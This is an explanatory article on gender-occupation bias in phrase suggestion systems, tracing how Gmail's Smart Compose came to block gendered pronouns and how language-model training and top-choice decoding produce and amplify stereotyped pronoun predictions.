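# Gender-occupation bias in phrase suggestion systems and the removal of gendered pronouns

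## What phrase suggestion systems do and how the pronoun problem was found

A phrase suggestion system is software that predicts the next words a person will write and offers to insert them. Phone keyboards and email programs include such systems. One of the best known is Smart Compose, which Google added to Gmail in May 2018. When a user types "Look f", Smart Compose may suggest "orward to seeing you", which the user can accept by pressing Tab. This example comes from *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which describes how Google built the feature.

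These systems learn from text written by people and reproduce its patterns, including some that their makers do not want. Before Smart Compose launched, a Google researcher noticed that it suggested "him" for an investor whose gender the message had not stated. Google responded by blocking every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun (he, him, his, she, her or hers). This kind of rule, called a pronoun filter, hides the suggestions from users but does not change the model that produces them.

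### Predicting the next words

The predictions come from a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words before it (the prefix). After the prefix "Please let me", a good model gives "know" a high probability, "in" a much lower one and "Tuesday" almost none. The model gets these probabilities from a large body of text, which for Smart Compose was emails that Gmail users had written.

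A suggestion of several words is a chain of such predictions. The model predicts one word, adds it to the prefix and predicts again. The probability of the whole phrase is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, …, wₘ | prefix) = P(w₁ | prefix) × P(w₂ | prefix, w₁) × … × P(wₘ | prefix, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

Suppose a user types "as", and the system gives "soon" a probability of 0.5, "as" a probability of 0.9 after "as soon", and "possible" a probability of 0.8 after "as soon as". The phrase "soon as possible" then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. The system calculates a pronoun's probability in the same way, from the words that precede it, including any that name an occupation.

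Besides the prefix, Smart Compose uses the subject line and, in a reply, the email that the user is answering, according to Wu (2018) in *Smart Compose*, a post on Google's research blog. Chen and colleagues also list the date, the time and the user's locale as inputs. In their example, a user has typed "I will work on T", and the model suggests "Thursday" if the previous email was "Thursday is great!" and "Tuesday" if it was "Tuesday is great!". None of these inputs is a record of the people a message mentions. If the text does not reveal whether an investor is a man or a woman, the model can rely only on the statistics of its training text.

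### Keyboards, Smart Reply and Smart Compose

How much an unwanted prediction matters depends partly on the product around the model. The classic phone keyboard offers several suggestions at once, each a single word or occasionally a very short phrase. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018) describes Gboard, Google's keyboard, which shows three candidates in a strip with the most probable in the middle. After "I love you", for example, it suggests "and", "too" and "so much". In one test on logged typing, the top candidate matched the user's next word about 16 percent of the time, and one of the three did so 27 percent of the time. The keyboard is therefore usually wrong, but this bothers hardly anyone because the user simply carries on typing. Predictive text is still widely used. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) cites a survey in which 44 percent of Americans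 reported using it at least somewhat often. Keyboards have also begun to offer longer suggestions. By 2023, Gboard made Smart Compose predictions as well, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023).

Smart Reply, an older Google feature, suggests complete replies to a message instead of continuing one the user is writing. In an example from *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), a user receives an email with the question "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" and sees three suggestions: "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." Tapping one fills in the reply.

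The model behind Smart Reply can choose its answers only from a prepared list. To build the list, Kannan and colleagues took the sentences that occurred most often in users' anonymized mail, a few million of them, and used an algorithm to group them by meaning. Human raters then checked the leading members of each group. The engineers wanted this restriction because a probable answer may still be inappropriate. Real mail is full of phrases like "thanks hon!", which would be jarring in a note to a stranger. With a list, Google can delete an unwanted answer before any user sees it.

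Smart Compose has no such list. It tries to suggest a continuation at almost every keystroke, in new messages as well as replies, and can suggest any sequence of words to which its model assigns a high enough probability. Its English vocabulary has 50,000 words, which allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-word strings. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones for any team of raters to read. Google also designed Smart Compose to show only its top suggestion, so it has to show "him", "her" or neither, while a keyboard can show both pronouns side by side.

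*Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email tools for phones, describes Smart Compose as supporting manual writing and Smart Reply as replacing it. Smart Compose probably takes less control over the message away from the writer, but it is harder to check for the company that has to answer for the suggestions.

### The investor and the nurse

Paul Lambert, then a product manager for Gmail, told Reuters how the problem was discovered, in a story Global News reprinted as *Google blocks gendered pronouns like ‘her’ or ‘him’*. In January 2018, a Google research scientist, whom Lambert did not name, typed "I am meeting an investor next week," and Smart Compose suggested the follow-up question "Do you want to meet him?"

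This suggestion alone does not show much about its cause. A model might suggest "him" for everybody because "him" was more common in its training text. That would also be a bias, but it would have nothing to do with investors.

Chen and colleagues report that the models followed "I am meeting an investor next week" with the question "Did you want to meet him". When the user wrote "a nurse" instead of "an investor", the question ended in "her". Only the occupation and its article changed, so the pronoun depended on the occupation rather than on a general preference for "him". Chen and colleagues call this gender-occupation bias, a model's tendency to predict one gender for a person because of the occupation named.

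The pair establishes that the bias existed in Smart Compose's models, but not how large it was. Chen and colleagues write that they "found instances" of the bias, but they publish only this one. They do not report how many occupations they tried, how often the pronoun followed the stereotype, or how far apart the probabilities of "him" and "her" were. A model could have suggested "him" after "investor" whether it gave the word a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent.

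The Reuters story described the problem as affecting nearly every major technology company, not just Google, and newer models have shown related behaviour. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 18 newer language models to infer who had written a neutral question. Many named a gender instead of declining, and most of these guessed male more often than female. The guesses of "female" clustered around topics such as caregiving and healthcare support. GPT-5 was an exception and almost always declined.

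### When Google acted and when the public heard

Lambert (2018) announced Smart Compose on 8 May 2018 in *SUBJECT*, a post on Google's blog, and promised it to ordinary Gmail users over the following weeks. The post does not mention pronouns. In a more technical post on 16 May, Wu acknowledged that language models can reflect human biases and produce unwanted associations, which Wu described as deeply entangled in the data, but did not disclose that Google was already blocking a class of words. Business customers received the feature on 26 September, according to Google's *Smart Compose in Gmail now available for G Suite* (2018).

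The rule became public on 27 November, more than six months after the launch, when Reuters published *Fearful of bias, Google blocks gender-based pronouns from new AI tool* (Dave, 2018). Much of the later coverage gave the impression that Google had just changed the product. A day after the Reuters story, Griffin wrote in The Independent that the feature "will no longer" help users with gendered pronouns (*Google removes pronouns from Gmail 'smart compose' feature*, 2018). The mistake is understandable, since the Reuters story itself used the phrase "new policy".

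A Google spokesperson gave Mashable a different order of events, saying that the company had noticed the pronoun bias in January 2018 and had taken measures against it before launching Smart Compose to users in May. In this version, only the disclosure came in November. This version relies on Google's word, but it matches Lambert's date for the discovery, and neither of the May posts contradicts it.

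If the filter was in place from the first day, the investor suggestion must have appeared in internal testing, and the public never used an unfiltered Smart Compose. Outsiders could not have counted how often it would have suggested "him" or "her", or compared users' mail before and after the filter was added. Research on how such suggestions affect people's writing has had to rely on other systems.

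### A wrong guess and a repeated guess

Google's product leaders told Reuters that the risk of predicting an individual's sex or gender identity incorrectly, and so offending users, was too high. "Not all 'screw ups' are equal," Lambert said, and gender was "a big, big thing" to get wrong. For example, a user writing about a woman who invests in start-ups might see the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?" If the user notices the mistake, it is an irritation. If the user presses Tab without reading closely, the email will call the investor a man, possibly with her copied in. The same suggestion would be correct for a male investor, so whether any harm occurs depends on the case.

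A different harm arises when a system makes the same guess across many messages, even if no single suggestion is wrong. Toni Van Pelt, then president of the National Organization for Women, told Mashable that if a woman uses AI that refers to an engineer as "him", "it may get in her brain that only men make good engineers". Baumler and Daumé class this sort of stereotyping as a representational harm, along with erasure and disparagement of a group. They study what they call distribution-based stereotyping, which a reader can detect only by checking how often many texts conform to a stereotype and how often they challenge it. An example would be a million emails in which every suggested engineer is male, though any one of those emails would be unremarkable.

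Van Pelt's remark is a conjecture about what happens in a reader's mind, made without evidence about email. Baumler and Daumé point to a standard model in social psychology in which stereotypes lead to prejudice and prejudice leads to discrimination. That model gives the concern a basis, but it describes stereotypes in general and does not establish that a few words in a draft, which the writer may ignore, are enough to start that process.

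The concern was hard to dismiss because so many people used Smart Compose. Gmail had 1.5 billion users in 2018, and Lambert told Reuters that Smart Compose assisted on 11 percent of messages sent from Gmail.com worldwide. Google's *Smart Compose comes to Pixel 3 and four new languages* reported that the feature saved people from typing more than a billion characters a week. Public Radio East's *Google Tweaks Email Program That Assumed An Investor Was Male* (2018) observed that so many messages created many opportunities for mistakes. These figures are now old, and Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* reported 3 billion Gmail users in January 2026. The 11 percent also covers every kind of assistance, most of it presumably harmless, such as suggesting "Have a great weekend!", so it doesn't measure how many people would have seen a gendered pronoun.

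Reducing one of these harms can increase the other. Suppose 80 of every 100 investors whom Gmail users write about are men. A system that always suggests "him" is wrong about 20 of them and never suggests "her". A system that chooses between the two pronouns at random, with equal probability, removes the stereotype but is wrong about 50 of them on average. An engineer who cares only about individual errors would choose the first system, while one who cares only about the overall pattern would choose the second and accept more than twice as many errors. A system that suggests no pronoun avoids both harms.

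## How language models learn to link occupations with pronouns

Smart Compose suggested "him" for an investor and "her" for a nurse because its training rewarded predictions that matched what people had written. A model trained this way learns to link "nurse" with "her" by the same process it learns to continue "look" with "forward", without any separate training on occupations or gender.

### What training rewards

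A language model starts with random internal settings (its parameters), and its first predictions are useless. During training, a program feeds it real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used, and adjusts the parameters so that this word would get a little more. Chen and colleagues describe the goal for Smart Compose as maximising the log probability of the correct continuation over all the examples in the training data. Each word of the text adds this amount to the total:

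log P(actual next word | prefix, context)

The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, and it heavily penalizes the model for giving the actual word a very low probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when the model gives that word a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 when it gives it 0.01.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the training emails contain 1,000 sentences in which the writer mentions "an investor" and then refers to that person as "him" or "her", and nothing else in the text gives the person's gender away. The writers used "him" 780 times and "her" 220 times. If the model gives "him" a probability of p and "her" the remaining 1 − p, the total log probability of the pronouns is

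L(p) = 780 ln p + 220 ln(1 − p)

This total is highest where its slope, 780/p − 220/(1 − p), is zero. That happens at p = 0.78, so the best-fitting prediction equals the frequency in the text.

| Probability given to "him" | Total log probability |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −693 |
| 0.78 | −527 |
| 0.90 | −589 |
| 1.00 | minus infinity |

A model that gave the two pronouns equal probability would score worse than one that exaggerated the pattern by giving the more common pronoun a probability of 0.90. Training therefore pushes a model away from an even split whenever the text is uneven, but not all the way to certainty, because a model that gave "her" zero probability would incur an infinite penalty the first time a writer used it. Here the model learns a 78 to 22 split, and the surrounding software determines what the user sees of it.

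Real models represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of keeping a tally for each occupation. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings. A model can therefore apply what it has learned about "investor" to "financier", even if "financier" rarely appeared near a pronoun.

The training objective, as well as the text, affects which pronouns a model chooses. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares pairs of models trained on the same text with different objectives. One model in each pair learned to predict the next word, and the other learned to fill in a blank using the words on both sides. On test sentences about occupations, split evenly between male and female stereotypes, both kinds favored male pronouns. The next-word models, the kind Smart Compose uses, did so slightly more, and the blank-filling models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often.

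### Why text and the workforce differ

The 78 percent in the example is a share of sentences, which may differ from the share of investors who are men. One much-discussed man can account for thousands of sentences, while most people in his line of work never appear in the text.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) compared US labour statistics with gender counts from a large collection of web news. Women made up 38.5 percent of managers in the labour statistics but only 5.18 percent of the mentions of "manager" in the news. For "doctor", the share of female mentions was 9.2 percent. Across occupations, the two sets of figures had a correlation of 0.67, but most occupations had a lower share of women in the news than in the workforce. Part of the difference may come from how the words are used, since "manager" in the news often means the manager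 of a sports team.

Rudinger and colleagues also tested three programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Women make up more than a third of managers but only a twentieth of the managers mentioned in the text. None of the programs predicted any female managers, because each program had to choose one answer.

More recent training text has the same slant. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, searched Dolma, the public training text of a language model called OLMo, for 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that shared a sentence with each. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words, and "homemaker" had the highest share, at 84.8 percent. To illustrate how few women such text describes, they cite a finding that fewer than 18 percent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. Their count is rough, because a sentence like "The nurse told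 him to sit down" links "nurse" to a male word whatever the nurse's gender. But such errors are unlikely to explain why the other 192 occupations appeared more often with male words.

Email could differ from both news and the web. People write emails about colleagues, clients and relatives more than about celebrities, so the pronouns in their mail might reflect the gender makeup of the workforce more closely, or less closely if senior people are overrepresented, since they probably get more meetings and more messages about those meetings. Chen and colleagues publish no counts, and their privacy rules barred everyone on the project, including the engineers, from reading the emails, so no one could check the sentences about investors to see where "him" came from.

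### What Smart Compose learned from

Chen and colleagues removed quoted and forwarded messages from their data so that the model would learn from what each user had composed. They also cut greetings such as "Hi John" and closings such as "Best regards, Mary", and replaced infrequent words and entities, including personal names, web addresses and phone numbers, with placeholder tokens. This left about 8 billion English messages, of which they used 80 percent for training and the rest for testing.

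Masking names makes it harder for a model to reveal private information, but it probably also left Smart Compose with fewer clues to a person's actual gender. If 400 of the 1,000 invented investor sentences also gave the investor's first name, the model could learn to expect "him" after "David" and "her" after "Maria", and it would need the occupation only for the other 600. Once a placeholder replaces every name, "investor" is the best clue left in all 1,000 sentences.

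The way the model processes earlier messages may have had a similar effect. In the design Google chose for production, the model receives the previous email as an average of its word embeddings. If that email contained "She can meet on Tuesday", the word "she" would contribute a little to the average, but the average would not preserve whom "she" referred to.

Masking names might have made the model rely more on occupations, but it cannot be the whole reason the model relies on them. The sentence that exposed the problem, "I am meeting an investor next week", contains no name to mask. The cleaning also left in other clues to gender, such as "my sister" or an earlier "he" in the same message. Cutting greetings should matter less than masking names in the body, because a greeting names the email's reader, whom the writer normally calls "you". Testing the effect of masking would require training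 a second model with the names left in, and Chen and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Measuring the link with sentence templates

The investor and nurse examples are a small version of the standard test. A researcher writes a sentence with a gap for an occupation, fills the gap with one job after another, and compares the probabilities of the pronouns that follow.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, with the rest going to other words. Their measure is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

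P(he | The nurse said that) / P(she | The nurse said that) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

A value of 1 would mean no preference. Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates with 169 occupations to make 2,873 sentences. The model gave singular "they" low probabilities. In the smallest version, the probability of "they" after "The … said that" ranged from 0.2 to 4.2 percent depending on the occupation, compared with 1.1 to 31.8 percent for "he".

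Another kind of template includes the pronoun, and the program must identify whom it refers to. In one sentence by Rudinger and colleagues, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". "She" refers to the paramedic, and changing it to "he" should make no difference. When they changed the pronoun in such sentences, the oldest of the three programs they tested gave a different answer in 68 percent of pairs and the newest in 13 percent. Zhao and colleagues published a similar test, WinoBias, in the same year and under the same main title, *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018). It covers 40 occupations and uses labour statistics to classify pairings of occupation and pronoun as pro-stereotypical (matching the stereotype) or anti-stereotypical. For instance, "nurse" with "she" is pro-stereotypical because about 90 percent of US nurses are women.

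All these tests need a standard of comparison, and the choice of standard can determine whether a model counts as biased. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish two common standards in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*. Under the first, a model should treat groups equally, and any consistent association between a group and a trait counts as stereotype bias. Under the second, researchers compare the model's output with real-world figures and call the difference deviation bias. The invented model that gives "him" a probability of 0.78 after "investor" is clearly biased when compared with an even split, but it has no deviation bias if 78 percent of real investors are men.

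Wang and colleagues treat the real-world figures as a description, not as a target for models. That seems right for email too, where a pronoun has to fit one particular person. Labour statistics still help to show whether a model repeats an imbalance in the workforce or adds to it.

### Evidence that training creates the link

The early evidence was correlational. In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan examined embeddings that a standard program derived from 840 billion words of text. According to *Attesting Biases and Discrimination using Language Semantics* (2019), their test scored the association between two words by the cosine of the angle between the words' embeddings, which is close to 1 when the two lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The researchers could predict the percentage of women in 50 US occupations from such associations. *Biased Embeddings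 from Wild Data* (2018) reports a correlation of 0.57 between word associations and the share of men and women in 62 British occupations.

Embeddings also reflect beliefs that employment figures do not explain. In *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), the gender associations of occupations matched people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each job was more closely than they matched the actual proportions of men and women in it. This is consistent with the idea that models learn from what people write. But a correlation cannot show that the pronouns in the text produced the link, since texts that differ in their pronouns also differ in many other ways.

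Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, avoided this problem by changing only the pronouns. They had trained a family of language models on public text in a fixed order and saved copies along the way. For four models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they went back to the copy saved with 7 percent of the training left, replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones, and ran the training to its end again. They repeated the experiment on one of these models with the last 21 percent of the training.

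On WinoBias, all the retrained models favoured the stereotypical pronoun less often than the originals, and the largest came to favour the anti-stereotypical pronoun. The original and retrained models had seen the same sentences in the same order, so the pronouns must have made the difference. Changing the pronouns hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text.

The experiment identifies a cause of bias but does not show how to build a fair model, because the altered text was skewed as far as possible in the opposite direction. Biderman and colleagues point out that neither of their two bias tests was originally designed for models that generate text. Scores on the second test fluctuated during training, and the researchers could not tell whether the models were changing or the test was unreliable.

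Vig and colleagues tested trained and untrained versions of GPT-2 on WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and measured how much the continuation changed when "she" became "he". The swap should have little effect on a model with no stereotype about nurses and farmers. The average effect was 0.07 in an untrained model with random parameters, 0.25 in the trained model of the same size, and 1.05 in the largest trained version. The larger models fit their training text more closely, and Vig and colleagues suggest that they absorb more of its bias for that reason.

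They then looked for the parts of the model that carry the link. The smallest standard version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it processes the current one. Vig and colleagues kept "she" in the sentence but set a head to the state it would have had if the sentence had said "he". If this alone changed the continuation, the head was passing on some of the pronoun's effect. They tested heads individually and in groups. Changing ten heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144, and the first six they selected were in two neighbouring layers in the middle of the model.

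In a related experiment, researchers replaced "nurse" with "man" in the simple templates and traced the effect through individual neurons. The strongest effects came from the embedding of the occupation word and the layer just after it. Part of the association with women therefore appears to be in the representation of "nurse" itself, before the model has combined it with much of the sentence.

The findings about these locations do not apply directly to Smart Compose, because the version Google put into production used a recurrent network, an older and faster design without such attention heads. The finding about embeddings may be more relevant, because a recurrent network also begins by looking up an embedding for each word.

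### How assistant training changes the pattern

Newer models get further training after they have learned to predict text. This post-training turns a program that continues a document into an assistant that follows instructions, and it can change which pronouns the model tends to use.

Thaler and colleagues compared three versions of OLMo with its training text. They gave each version prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", collected more than 3 million responses, and kept those whose gendered words were all male or all female. They calculated how far each occupation was from an even split between the two. The average distance was 0.25 in the training text, equivalent to a 75 to 25 split in either direction, and 0.35, or 85 to 15, in the output of the base model, the version before post-training. The base model amplified the imbalance, mostly by underrepresenting women.

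Post-training reversed much of this. The average distance fell to 0.21 and 0.25 in the two later versions, and the last version over-represented women in most occupations. But jobs held mostly by men were still the least likely to produce a female character. Thaler and colleagues offer a partial explanation: the split between male and female words in the first set of post-training examples was 61 to 39, less skewed than in the original text.

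In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of a newer model, OLMo 3, at four points in its training. They tested the base model, and then the model after each of three further stages: training on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks that a computer can mark. At each point, the model wrote short stories about people in 15 occupations, with or without a university degree, from prompts that did not specify gender. A second model labelled the main character in each of the 9,600 stories as male, female or neither. Its labels were correct 90.5 percent of the time on a separate set of stories whose prompts had specified the gender.

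After the three stages, the odds of a female character were 2.31, 2.77 and 3.14 times those of the base model. A factor of 3.14 would raise the share of female characters in an occupation from 50 to 76 percent, or from 10 to 26 percent. Except in the most male-dominated occupations, the share of female characters was higher than the share of women in US labour statistics for 2025, and the gap grew at each stage.

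Post-training moved most occupations towards "she" but kept their ranking, so the pronoun still depended on the job. A secretary had about eight times an artist's odds of being a woman, and a nurse about seven times. A programmer had about a seventh of the artist's odds, and a carpenter less than a hundredth.

Word counts cannot explain the shift. Gadhia and colleagues searched the roughly 2.1 million examples from the first stage of post-training and found only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones. Mentions of the 15 occupations in those examples were mostly male. As in the investor example, this text should have strengthened the link between the occupations and "he". Something else about the training must have had the opposite effect, but the study does not identify it.

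Post-training also changed how the model wrote when the prompt did state the gender. Stories about men became more varied in content at every stage. The gain for stories about women was smaller than for men after the first stage, and too small to distinguish from zero after the other two.

The overall rise in female characters is clearer than the order of the stages, because the uncertainty ranges for the three factors overlap heavily. The base model also needed a differently worded prompt because it could not follow instructions, and that wording may explain some of the jump at the first stage. Thaler and colleagues' comparison has a similar problem. Their older base model under-represented women compared with the workforce, while the base version of OLMo 3 over-represented them in nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues checked before choosing their 15. The models were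 trained on different text, and the newer study's prompt explicitly called for details such as a name and a gender, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

Commercial models lean in the same direction as the later versions of OLMo. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, by Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025), compared 22 models, the newest from spring 2025. One test used the prompt "My friend is a [job]" with 40 male-dominated and 40 female-dominated jobs. Claude 4 Sonnet continued with "she" in 72 percent of cases, "he" in 26 percent and "they" in 2 percent. Llama 4 also favoured "she", while Qwen 3 and two Gemini 1.5 models used "he" and "she" more evenly. Few models used "they" more than a tenth of the time. Shan and colleagues interpret the lean towards "she" as overcorrection by developers, which is plausible, but they could not examine the models' training to confirm it.

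These pooled shares can mislead. A model that wrote "he" for all 40 male-dominated jobs and "she" for all 40 female-dominated ones would follow the stereotype perfectly, and it would still come out at 50 percent each. The study's score for occupational fairness does catch such a model, because it looks at each prompt separately:

score = 1 − average over prompts of Σ (share of each pronoun group − 1/G)²

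G is the number of pronoun groups, which include newer pronouns such as "xe" and "ze". The perfectly stereotyped model would score only about 0.1. A model that divided every job evenly between "he" and "she" would score about 0.6. A higher score would require the newer pronouns, which none of the 22 models used unprompted. The score measures how close a model comes to an even split across all the groups, so it does not show whether the model exaggerates the gender imbalance in the workforce or merely repeats it.

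These results mean that a newer model would not necessarily solve the investor problem in a phrase suggestion system. It might suggest "her" more often, and so be wrong about more men, while still suggesting "him" for the mechanic.

### What templates miss in real email

A template removes everything that might reveal a person's gender. Real emails often contain such clues, and a model that strongly favors one pronoun on templates may still choose the right one when an earlier sentence contains "she".

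The strength of a system's lean toward one pronoun is also a poor guide to how many errors it makes. Suppose a system always suggests "him" for both carpenters and managers. Measured against an even split, its lean is equally strong for both. But most carpenters are men, so "him" would usually be correct for them, while for managers it would be wrong about 385 times in 1,000 if email reflected the US figures that Rudinger and colleagues cite. Managers probably also come up in far more emails than carpenters, and a list that weights every occupation equally hides both this difference and the difference in error rates.

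In *Exposing the Unsaid*, Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) also review evidence that short, fixed templates can reveal a model's grammatical habits instead of its associations with the words in the gap. They recommend varying the prompt and examining hundreds of possible continuations. Occupation templates also miss gender preferences unrelated to occupations. In *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), most of the models tested preferred the masculine version of a sentence about someone who, "restless", had "wandered until dusk". If a model prefers the masculine version even there, a general habit may partly explain why it suggests "him" after "investor".

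Rudinger and colleagues warn that their template sentences can demonstrate bias in a system but cannot prove its absence. In Smart Compose, Google blends its general model with a small one that it trains on each user's sent mail, so the same sentence can produce different pronoun probabilities for two users. No public template test covers this variation.

Google could test this more directly with real emails in which the writer used "him" or "her". It would hide the pronoun and compare the model's prediction with the writer's choice, separately for each occupation. Chen and colleagues set aside a fifth of their data, about 1.6 billion messages, to test how well the model predicted text in general. A program could run the pronoun comparison on the same messages without anyone reading them.

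## How a probability becomes a suggestion on the screen

Gmail shows the user either one pronoun or no suggestion, so it can turn the model's moderate preference for one pronoun, such as the hypothetical 78 to 22 split after "investor", into an absolute one.

### From a keystroke to a list of candidates

When a user starts writing, Gmail checks whether the message is eligible for Smart Compose and, if so, opens a connection to a server. Every new keystroke then sends a request. Chen and colleagues required the server to answer 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds, because people begin to notice a delay at about 100. An early version took hundreds of milliseconds on ordinary processors, according to Wu, and Google cut this to tens of milliseconds by moving the work to its own AI chips.

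The server first looks up embeddings for the subject line and the other context, and attaches these embeddings to every word it processes afterwards. It then runs the model over the words the user has typed to build an internal state that represents the text so far, a step called prefix encoding. The server saves this state between requests, so it usually has to process only what the user has added since the last one.

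Next, the server looks for continuations with beam search, which builds several candidate phrases word by word. At each step it extends every candidate with each of the most likely next words, then keeps only the most probable of the resulting phrases. It can also drop unwanted words at this point. If the user has stopped in the middle of a word, the first step considers only words that fit the letters already typed. A candidate is complete when it reaches the end of a sentence or a maximum length.

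### The confidence score

The server ranks the candidates by a confidence score, which Chen and colleagues describe in words as a length-normalised log conditional probability. The simplest formula that fits this description, for a suggestion of m words, is

score = (1/m) × [log P(w₁ | prefix, context) + … + log P(wₘ | prefix, context, w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)]

The sum is the logarithm of the phrase's probability. Each extra word adds a negative number, so without dividing by m, a long suggestion would nearly always score lower than a short one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same reason for normalising beam-search scores in general.

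Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user has typed "I am meeting an investor next week. Do". The model gives "you" a probability of 0.8, then "want" 0.5, "to" 0.9 and "meet" 0.5. After "meet", it gives "him" 0.48, "her" 0.32 and "them" 0.08, with the rest going to words such as "the". The split between "him" and "her" is therefore 60 to 40. A question mark follows each pronoun with a probability of 0.9 and counts as a word, so each suggestion is six words long.

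| Suggestion | Probability of the phrase | Natural logarithm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| you want to meet him? | 0.078 | −2.55 | −0.43 |
| you want to meet her? | 0.052 | −2.96 | −0.49 |
| you want to meet them? | 0.013 | −4.35 | −0.72 |

If the server kept only two candidates at each step, it would discard "them" before the phrase was complete.

The best candidate must still reach the triggering threshold, the lowest score at which Gmail shows a suggestion. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold to produce a target coverage, the share of occasions on which Gmail shows a suggestion. For coverage of a quarter, for example, they would pick the score that a quarter of the best candidates reach. Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese each have their own threshold, which keeps coverage similar across languages.

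A suggestion that passes the threshold may still not be what the writer wanted to say. Chen and colleagues compared suggestions with what people typed next in real emails. They tested two models of the kind Google put into production. Among the suggestions that passed the threshold, one-word suggestions matched about 85 percent of the time, and five-word suggestions matched only 32 to 36 percent of the time.

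### How a 60 to 40 lean becomes "him" every time

Gmail shows only the top candidate, so the 40 percent probability the model gives "her" has no effect on what users see. If 100 users write the investor message above and the suggestion passes the threshold, all 100 see "him".

The system could instead sample, picking a pronoun at random according to the model's probabilities. About 60 users would then see "him" and 40 would see "her", which preserves the model's lean without exaggerating it. But sampling makes more mistakes. If 60 of the 100 investors are men, always suggesting "him" is right 60 times, while sampling is right only 52 times on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). A team that judges its system by how often suggestions match what people type therefore has good reason to show the top choice.

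Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's output is more skewed than the data it learned from. The term comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, the group that later built WinoBias. They trained a program to label the activity in a photo and the people taking part. Women were the cooks in 67 percent of the training photos of cooking and in 84 percent of the program's predictions. For serving, the share of men fell from 40 percent in the training photos to 12 percent in the predictions. Across all activities, the program increased the existing skew by an average of 5 percentage points. This is far less than the jump from 60 to 100 percent in the email example, presumably because a photo usually shows whether the cook is a man or a woman, while the investor message contains no such clue.

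Some of that increase could have come from the program's probabilities, before it chose any label. Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, used the same collection of photos to measure the skew in the probabilities and in the top choices separately. The probabilities were 3.2 points more skewed than the training data, and the top choices were 9.7 points more skewed. The researchers then adjusted the probabilities until their average amplification was close to zero, but the top choices were still 6.7 points more skewed than the training data. Jia and colleagues attribute the remaining amplification to the requirement to pick a single answer.

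### Evidence from systems that write text

Translation programs have to make a choice much like Gmail's, because they normally output one sentence. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared beam search with sampling for translating German into English. Where the human translation had "she", sampling also produced "she" 35 percent of the time, and beam search did so 4 percent of the time. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 percent.

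These gaps probably overstate the effect of beam search. To compare translations of equal overall quality, Roberts and colleagues used a fully trained model for sampling but stopped training the beam-search model a third of the way through its first pass over the data. An undertrained model may handle rarer pronouns badly for reasons unrelated to beam search. In their tests on fully trained models, however, beam search still favoured the pronouns that were more common in the training text. These were male pronouns in English and "sie" in German, which is more common than "er" because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

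The same pattern appears in newer models that lean female. Gadhia and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks its most likely word. Raising the temperature by about 0.3 multiplied the odds of a female character by 0.71, so the model wrote about more women at lower temperatures. Thaler and colleagues found that sampling settings and prompt type together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in gender. But all four of their settings used random sampling, so they did not test a system that always shows its top choice.

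Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, tested how the method of choosing words affects the gender of main characters in stories about people in 60 occupations. With Qwen 2.5, a model that writes from left to right, 78.6 percent of main characters were female with sampling and 81.7 percent when the model always took its most likely word. This small difference in the overall share may hide a larger loss of variety within each occupation. A model that always takes its most likely word writes the same story each time it gets the same prompt, so the main character's gender never varies for that prompt.

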